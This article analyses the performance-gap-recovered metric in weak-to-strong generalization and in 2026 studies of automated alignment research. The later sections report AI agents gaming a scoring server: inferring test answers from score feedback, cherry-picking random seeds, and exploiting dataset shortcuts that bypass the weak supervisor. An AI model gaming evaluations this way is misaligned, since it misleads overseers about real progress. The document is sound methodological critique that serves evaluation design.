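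On chess, the supervisor's score is a stricter floor than the untrained models' score. Untrained models scored zero because they often failed to write a valid move. The supervisor scored 28.5%, but only after brief training on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles. With zero as the floor, part of the student's performance-gap-recovered score comes from learning how to write down a move.

The choice of floor also changes how large an improvement looks. Filtering raised the student's accuracy on general knowledge by 6.2 points, which adds 84 percentage points to the performance-gap-recovered score with one floor and 16 with the other.

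Mixing floors is an easy mistake to make. In a further test on mathematics, the student scored 45.8% before training, 51.1% after training on filtered labels and 51.7% after training on correct ones, while its supervisor scored 43.5%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 92.2% recovery for the filtered labels, which is consistent with using the supervisor's score as the floor. Their stated formula, which uses the student's score before training, gives 89.3%. The other methods in the table follow that formula, so the table slightly overstates the filter's lead.

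When a student has several supervisors, researchers must also choose how to set the floor. Cui and colleagues calculated a PGR for each supervisor's floor and averaged the results. Two of their students both scored 83.2% on science questions, but one had a PGR of 0.60 and the other 0.64. The first had learned only from TinyLlama, the best of the five supervisors. The second had learned from all five, so its average included four lower floors, which raised its PGR.

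A weaker supervisor can produce a higher PGR even when its student is slightly less accurate. With the confidence loss, OPT-1.3B's student scored 84.1% with a PGR of 0.71, while BLOOM-1B1's student scored 84.3% with a PGR of 0.68. The difference in accuracy is well within the variation between runs, but the difference in PGR would lead a reader to prefer OPT-1.3B's student. BLOOM-1B1 had the lower PGR because it scored 3 points higher than OPT-1.3B on its own, which left a smaller gap to recover.

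The same effect appears when researchers improve one supervisor. If the floor rises from 60% to 70% and the student improves from 66% to 72%, with the ceiling still at 80%, PGR falls from 0.30 to 0.20. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, giving the supervisor more correct labels could also lower PGR. PGR is therefore a poor guide for choosing a supervisor.

### Choosing the ceiling

Burns and colleagues intended the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows about a task. In practice, it is the score from a particular training run, and researchers decide how much data and tuning that run gets.

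If the ceiling model trains on the same examples as the student, but with correct labels instead of weak ones, the gap between the two models measures how much the supervisor's mistakes lower the student's performance. Dong and colleagues also trained their ceiling model on the supervisor's correctly labelled training examples. That ceiling is closer to the best a developer could do with every label, but the student can then fall short partly because it saw fewer examples.

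Training only the ceiling model poorly raises PGR, because it narrows the gap between the floor and the ceiling. PGR usually falls if the student is poorly trained too. If the student and the ceiling in the opening example each lose 4 points, the student drops to 62% and the ceiling to 76%, and PGR falls from 0.30 to 0.125.

Some published ceilings are very low. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B on correct answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and used its score of 12.6% as a ceiling. Shi and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B as a weak supervisor, and it scored 74.8% on the same benchmark. Instruction tuning involves much more training, so a gap is expected, but 12.6% very likely understates Llama 3 8B's ability in school mathematics.

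The ceiling also determines what "near-lossless" means in the title of the 2026 study by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. They use the term when they find no statistically significant difference between a student trained on filtered weak labels and one trained on the same number of correct labels. On general knowledge, they found no significant difference for five of the eight students. Filtered labels did significantly better for one student, and correct labels did significantly better for the other two.

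For each general-knowledge benchmark, the label budget was the number of training questions the supervisor had answered correctly, up to 2,000. The filter could pick its most trustworthy labels from the whole pool, but the ceiling model was never trained on the whole pool with correct labels. The result shows that well-chosen weak labels can be about as useful as an equal number of correct ones, but it doesn't show that a developer would lose almost nothing by having no correct labels. A small test set also makes a finding of no significant difference more likely.

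On chess, where every student trained on 50,000 puzzles, the experiments include other runs that could have served as the ceiling.

| Student | Score with filtered weak labels | Possible ceiling | Ceiling score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | Correct labels | 39.9% | 110% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | Correct labels for the puzzles the filter chose | 43.6% | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.4% | Correct labels | 36.3% | 98% |
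| Qwen3-4B | 35.4% | Correct labels, half as many puzzles | 38.7% | 92% |

For Qwen3-14B, most of the apparent 10% surplus disappears when the ceiling model gets equally well-chosen puzzles. For Qwen3-4B, the ceiling model did better with half the data, which suggests that the full run was unlucky or badly tuned.

Even 43.6% was well below what Qwen3-14B could reach. When the researchers trained a chain of models, each supervising the next larger one, the final Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%. The filter did help, raising the same model's accuracy from 38.1% to 44.1% without any chain, but the 110% recovery is due in large part to a low ceiling.

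### Scores below 0, above 1 and without meaning

PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, and it has no lower limit. Its size is a bad measure of how far the student fell below its supervisor, because PGR divides that shortfall by the gap between floor and ceiling. Guo and Yang report two students with a PGR of about −2.4 after naive fine-tuning. One scored 18.5 points below its supervisor on questions about everyday ethics, where the gap was 7.5 points. The other scored only 2.4 points below its supervisor on GSM8K, where the gap was a single point.

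A value above 1 means the student scored above the ceiling. This can happen by chance or because the ceiling model was badly trained, but the weak labels may also be better than the official ones. Chess puzzles often have more than one good move, and the dataset accepts only one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the trusted moves that the dataset counted as wrong and found that 66% led to a winning checkmate. Replacing these moves with the official ones lowered the students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The official labels therefore seem slightly worse for training, but the effect is too small to explain most of the filter's benefit.

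The formula divides by zero if the floor equals the ceiling, and gives a number with the wrong sign if the floor is above the ceiling. Guo and Yang had a floor above the ceiling on two of the four datasets where Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Mistral scored 89.4% and the ceiling model scored 89.1%.

| Student on HellaSwag | Accuracy | What the formula would give |
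|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 86.6% | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered labels | 90.0% | −2.0 |

The student that did worse than both references would have a PGR of 9.3, and the student that beat both would have a PGR of −2.0. Guo and Yang rightly mark PGR as invalid in these cases. The problem may lie partly in the data, because the supervisor learned from the correct labels in the training set and the ceiling model from those in the validation set. Another possible cause is that Llama 3 8B wasn't the stronger model on these tasks, in which case the experiment doesn't test weak-to-strong generalization.

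A researcher who leaves such pairs out of an average should say how many there were. Otherwise readers will see only the pairs where the design worked.

### Averages of ratios

Papers often combine results from several tasks, either by averaging the PGRs or by adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing. The two methods can disagree about whether the student improved. Guo and Yang give these accuracies for Llama 3 8B after training on Mistral's filtered labels:

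| Task | Floor | Student | Ceiling | Reported PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.9% | 60.3% | 60.9% | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12.6% | −1.07 |

The student scored 2.4 points above its supervisor on one task and 1.1 points below it on the other, for a total gain of 1.3 points. Dividing that by the total gap of 4 points gives 0.33. The average of the two PGRs is −0.14, which suggests that the student did worse than its supervisor overall, even though its total gain was positive.

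An average of ratios gives every task equal weight, so noise from a single task with a tiny gap can distort the result. A ratio of averages weights each task by its gap, which reduces the effect of that noise but lets a task with a very wide gap dominate. It also requires all the scores to be in the same units. The median, which Burns and colleagues used for some of their language results, is less sensitive to extreme values, but a few complete failures may barely change it.

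The choice matters little when the gaps are similar. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the five PGRs for the student with five supervisors average 0.64, and using the supervisors' average score as the floor gives about the same PGR.

### What a larger test set changed

Shi and colleagues first tested their DeepSeek students on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark and later on 5,000. The table lists the students by the agreement threshold used to filter their training questions.

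| Model | 500 questions | PGR | 5,000 questions | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4% | 0 | 9.34% | 0 |
| Student, 30% agreement | 21.2% | 1.20 | 19.96% | 0.99 |
| Student, 40% agreement | 19.6% | 1.00 | 17.58% | 0.76 |
| Student, 50% agreement | 17.6% | 0.76 | 16.84% | 0.70 |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 1 | 20.12% | 1 |

They attribute the lower PGRs on the larger test to the supervisor's lower score, but the students' own lower scores account for much more of the decline. If only the floor had fallen, from 11.4% to 9.34%, the first student's PGR would have dropped from 1.20 to 1.16, the second's would have stayed at 1.00, and the third's would have risen from 0.76 to 0.81. A lower floor reduces PGR only for a student above the ceiling. If only the first student's score had fallen, its PGR would have dropped to 1.04.

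Chance could easily explain differences of this size. By the formula above, the standard error of the first student's PGR on 500 questions is about 0.34 if the errors in the three scores are independent, and about 0.24 if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. On 5,000 questions, it is between 0.05 and 0.07.

Selection probably contributed too, because these three thresholds scored highest of the seven the researchers tried on the 500 questions, and scores picked for being high tend to fall on a new test. Of the 13 students, counting those from the second stage of training, 7 beat the ceiling on the small test and only 3 on the large one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the 500 questions are a reliable substitute for the full set. That seems fair for rough comparisons of accuracy, but not for deciding whether a student has recovered the whole gap.

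Their GSM8K results show how differences in gap width can mislead. The best version of their method improved on naive fine-tuning by 6.3 points for Llama 3 and 10.6 points for DeepSeek. The order reverses in PGR, where Llama gained 1.13 and DeepSeek gained 0.39, because Llama's gap was 5.6 points and DeepSeek's was 27.3.

### Debate results as a share of the gap

The table applies the formula to the hidden-text experiments by Khan and colleagues, with the judge alone as the floor and the full-access judge as the ceiling.

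| Judges | Judge alone | Ceiling | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 92.5%, measured | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| People | 60% | 89%, borrowed from earlier readers | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| People | 60% | 100%, the highest possible | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Debate raised scores by about 28 points for both human and model judges, but that gain is a much larger share of the gap for human judges, and almost all of it with the borrowed ceiling of 89%. The true ceiling for Khan's questions is between 89% and 100%, so debate with human judges recovered between 0.70 and 0.97 of the gap if the floor and the debate score are right.

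Uncertainty about the ceiling matters far more than uncertainty about the floor. With an 89% ceiling, moving the judge-alone score from 55% to 65% changes the performance-gap-recovered score by only about 0.01, while raising the ceiling to 90% lowers it by 0.03. The model result is more trustworthy because the researchers measured its ceiling directly.

When consultancy is the floor, whether human or model judges seem to benefit more from debate depends on the borrowed ceiling. Debate recovers 0.56 of the gap between floor and ceiling for model judges. For human judges, it recovers 0.91 of the gap with a ceiling of 89% and 0.45 with a ceiling of 100%.

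These fractions aren't comparable with those from weak-to-strong training, because the gap in Khan's experiments comes from hiding a story from the judge, while the gap in a training experiment comes from wrong labels and a smaller model. A debate that recovers 0.62 of the first gap can't be ranked against a training method that recovers half of the second.

### What to report beside PGR

A paper that reports PGR should also give the three raw scores with their confidence intervals. The opening example might read: "Floor 60%, student 66%, ceiling 80%, on 1,000 shared questions; PGR 0.30, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.43." That interval assumes the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. Researchers who have each model's results on each question can bootstrap the interval instead. They should also repeat the training runs for all three models, so that the interval reflects variation between runs as well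 as the choice of questions.

Readers also need to know what produced the labels behind the floor, how many correct labels the ceiling model received, and how much tuning each model got. If more than one floor or ceiling is reasonable, reporting PGR for each takes very little extra work, and doing so matters even more when researchers are optimising a method for PGR. If the confidence interval for the gap between floor and ceiling includes zero, researchers should leave PGR out and report only the raw scores.

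## What happened when gap recovered became the target

Researchers usually calculate PGR after training is finished. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues from April 2026, made it the target of a search. Nine AI agents invented training methods, tested them and received a PGR score for each submission. Two people had spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

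### Models, tasks and baselines

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between them was wide and each training run took under two hours. Each of the three tasks had two possible answers.

| Task | Training and similar test data | Different or harder test data |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
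| Is this mathematical solution right? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program right? | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

The researchers tuned five baselines by hand. The first was naive fine-tuning, and the second trained only on labels the supervisor was confident about. In the third, unsupervised elicitation, the student supplied its own labels. The fourth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The fifth was zero-shot prompting, with a prompt Anthropic had optimised for its own pretrained models. Most scored around 0.2.

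The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and the baseline code, and could read the other agents' findings. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

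The agents searched for methods on the chat task without ever seeing the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, with no limit on the number of submissions.

### The human score as a control

The 0.23 is a reasonable estimate of what a week of tuning four published methods can achieve, but a much weaker guide to what people could have achieved under the agents' conditions. In a week, two people would put in 112 hours at eight hours a day, or 336 if they worked around the clock, compared with the agents' 800. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, started with the baseline code, and could have any number of attempts scored.

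One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that these differences mattered. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. This method scored 0.68, while the human-tuned baseline that trained on confident labels scored at most 0.23. The second phase may explain the whole difference in scores, but a person might well have tried something like it with more time and a brief to look for new methods.

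Picking the luckiest of many attempts is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The best of 1,000 equally good attempts is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so luck would raise PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 only if the standard deviation between attempts were about 0.23. However, the agents used each score to decide what to try next, which can inflate results much faster than picking the best of many random attempts.

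### How a test set becomes a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between models and a test set to estimate how good the chosen model is. The estimate is trustworthy if the test questions had no influence on the choice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that standard corrections for testing many models work only if the researcher fixes the list of models in advance, so they fail when earlier scores shape later models.

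*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses an attack, adapted from work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, that shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest will score about 55%, but a majority vote of the roughly 500 programs that scored above 50% will get about 71% of these questions right. On new questions the vote will get 50%, because the programs are still guessing at random.

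The danger grows with the amount of feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a bound that builds on the work of Dwork and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − *δ*:

difference between test accuracy and true accuracy ≤ √[ln(2*M* / *δ*) / (2*n*)]

*n* is the number of test questions, and *M* is the number of different feedback histories the search could have produced. For 5,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound gives:

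| Feedback during the search | *M* | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (one model, fixed in advance) | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 2⁵⁰ | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 26 points |

A numerical score reveals more than a yes or no, so unlimited scoring leaves practically no guarantee.

These are worst cases, and ordinary research rarely comes close to them. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts each, and the validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents had never used. Telling the agents only whether each model beat the previous best worked just as well as giving them its validation score. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result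 on unused data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The agents in the April study fell between these two conditions. They couldn't see the labels, but some worked out the answers to individual test questions from changes in their score. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". They considered limiting submissions, but found that only a limit of around ten over hundreds of hours stopped the tricks. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully.

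### Raising PGR without the supervisor

The PGR formula doesn't account for how the student got its score, so any pattern that predicts the right answers will raise PGR, even if the student doesn't use the weak labels.

The agents found several such patterns. In the mathematics data, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and pick that one. In the coding data, several language models had written the programs, and some wrote correct programs more often than others. One agent learned to group the programs by likely author and judge each group as a whole. Other agents wrote tests and ran the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but bypasses both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries of this kind. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, even though they had already balanced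 right and wrong programs at every difficulty level to remove one obvious clue.

Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks, because the same patterns held in the harder test data. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main search.

A method can also raise PGR legitimately while making little use of the supervisor. One method that scored 0.93 finds, without labels, a direction in the strong model's activations that separates the better reply from the worse one. It uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better" and which training examples to trust. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two replies swap places. Wen and colleagues explicitly allowed such methods. The success of these methods is evidence about how to elicit what a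 model knows, but weaker evidence that a student can learn a task from a flawed teacher. Retraining with the weak labels shuffled would help show how much each method depends on them.

### From chat data to Claude Sonnet 4

The agents' methods did well on the chat test data, including the part drawn from different datasets. But the scores the agents had been receiving came from this same data, so it was not truly held out. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods.

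| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, used in the search | Agents' best | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Agents' best | PGR 0.94 |
| Mathematics | Agents' second | PGR 0.75 |
| Coding | Agents' best | PGR 0.47 |
| Coding | Agents' second | Made performance worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chat preferences | Another leading method (PGR 0.78 in the search) | +0.5 points, within noise |

The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since luck on the chat test questions can't carry over to a different task. On coding, the best method's score fell by half but was still about double the human-tuned baseline's. The second method failed on coding because it relied on the student's zero-shot judgments, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. If the researchers used test scores to retune the settings, all four transfer results are somewhat inflated.

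The last test used Anthropic's production training system and a much larger model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the full report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, so the test doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done on Sonnet 4. The half-point result also can't be compared with a PGR, because a PGR depends on the gap between floor and ceiling as well.

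The method corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. It asks the pretrained strong model which reply is better, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on that sort of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

probability that A is better ∝ (strong model's probability for A) × (probability of the weak label if A is better)

For example, suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time and prefers reply A. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability for B is 83%, and the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the combined probability for A is 63%, and the method keeps the weak label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help correct the labels again.

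On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to make much difference. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked the model to answer immediately with a single letter, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. This is plausible, since other pretrained models have scored near chance with a simple prompt on tasks they could do well, but it remains a guess until someone repeats the experiment and lets the model reason. Wen and colleagues also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. Both explanations may be true, because a method that depends on informative one-letter answers will work only with models that give them.

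### What an untouched dataset controls for

If researchers keep a dataset out of the search and score the final method on it once, the result can't benefit from lucky seeds, hundreds of earlier scores or labels that leaked through the scoring server. They also need to score the human-tuned baseline on the same data, or the comparison will penalise only the agents.

Such a dataset doesn't rule out shortcuts that work on both it and the original, as happened with the harder mathematics and coding questions. Researchers need data from another source or task to detect those shortcuts, and another model to detect tricks that depend on a particular model. They also have to avoid using the dataset to develop the method. If they revise the method after a disappointing result, a second score on the same dataset is no longer an independent test.

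*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that experimenters score the final result themselves on data the agents never touched, and report how far that score falls below the search score. In the study's first experiment, the raw score couldn't distinguish a better algorithm from one that had merely overfitted. It's hard to predict which methods will transfer. The researchers expected that one agent's solution wouldn't, but its core transferred best.

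Researchers who can't get enough fresh data can instead limit what the search learns from each test, as the yes-or-no feedback did. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes such a system for agents that keep reusing one benchmark, with statistical guarantees for the improvements it accepts. These guarantees cover accuracy on more data of the same kind, but not whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count that among the judgments people still have to make when agents optimise alignment metrics.

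### The August study and its ceiling

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the problem out of a small open model. There was no weak supervisor. On each benchmark, the score was:

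gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

The 1 stands for a perfect score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of them.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Weak supervisor | The same model before training |
| Ceiling | Strong model trained on correct labels | Perfect score |
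| People | Two, for seven days | 28, for up to eight hours per idea |
| What people did | Tuned four methods, using their results | Wrote proposals and saw no results |
| Agents | Nine, for 800 hours in total | Five per problem, for up to 48 hours each |

A perfect score is a stricter ceiling than a trained model's score, and poor training can't lower it. But it may be unattainable if some of the benchmark's answers or automated graders are wrong. Because the ceilings and floors both differ, the August percentages can't be compared with April's 0.97.

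### Which people closed 20% of the gap

Anthropic illustrated the August results by comparing agents, which closed 85% of the gap, with human researchers, who closed 20%. Both figures are for deception alone. The 85% is the average for the best method from each of several runs of the search (the run shown in detail reached 82%). The 20% is the average for proposals from six of the 28 researchers, not the result for the best of the six.

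Anthropic also states that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal therefore closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on which run the claim refers to and whether "20%" means 20 percentage points or a fifth more. The agents' lead falls from 65 points to between 14 and 20 when their best method is compared with the best human proposal.

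Even that comparison favours the agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards, and that the people couldn't revise their ideas. The scoring made this a bigger disadvantage, because a method that damaged the model's general abilities too much counted as zero, and only the agents could try again after that. On three of the seven problems people worked on, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

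The time limit was also much tighter than in April, when two people had a week and could learn from their results. But the August group was larger, and every member had written a paper on at least one of the problems. The comparison looks fairer on cost. At $150 an hour, one human idea could cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computing power for training.

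Another experiment in the study suggests that revision matters more than the initial idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from the human proposals and let the agents improve them. These did about as well as 30 searches where the agents chose their own direction. The agents could abandon the human idea, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that people who could run and revise their methods would have closed much more of the gap. An earlier version of the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version dropped "reliably" from the title and described the human methods in its abstract as "one-shot".

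### Did the August gains hold up?

Chen and colleagues included several checks that the April study lacked. They kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tests another in invented scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. The methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of these audits, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

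Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential for gains to carry over to other benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On the other two benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains didn't carry over either.

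Higher scores didn't always mean safer models, even with several benchmarks. Petri rates deception from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no measurable improvement in the audit. Chen and colleagues compared only four methods on each of two problems, so their results don't settle whether the benefit levels off.

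All ten winning methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as leaving capabilities intact. The methods passed the check because, with 200 questions, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Cheating was rare. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as winners.

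The August study also returned to production models, where the April method had shown no clear effect. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Sonnet 5 developed its method directly on the production model, so the method didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score throughout, and 65% was the best result from more than 50 attempts.
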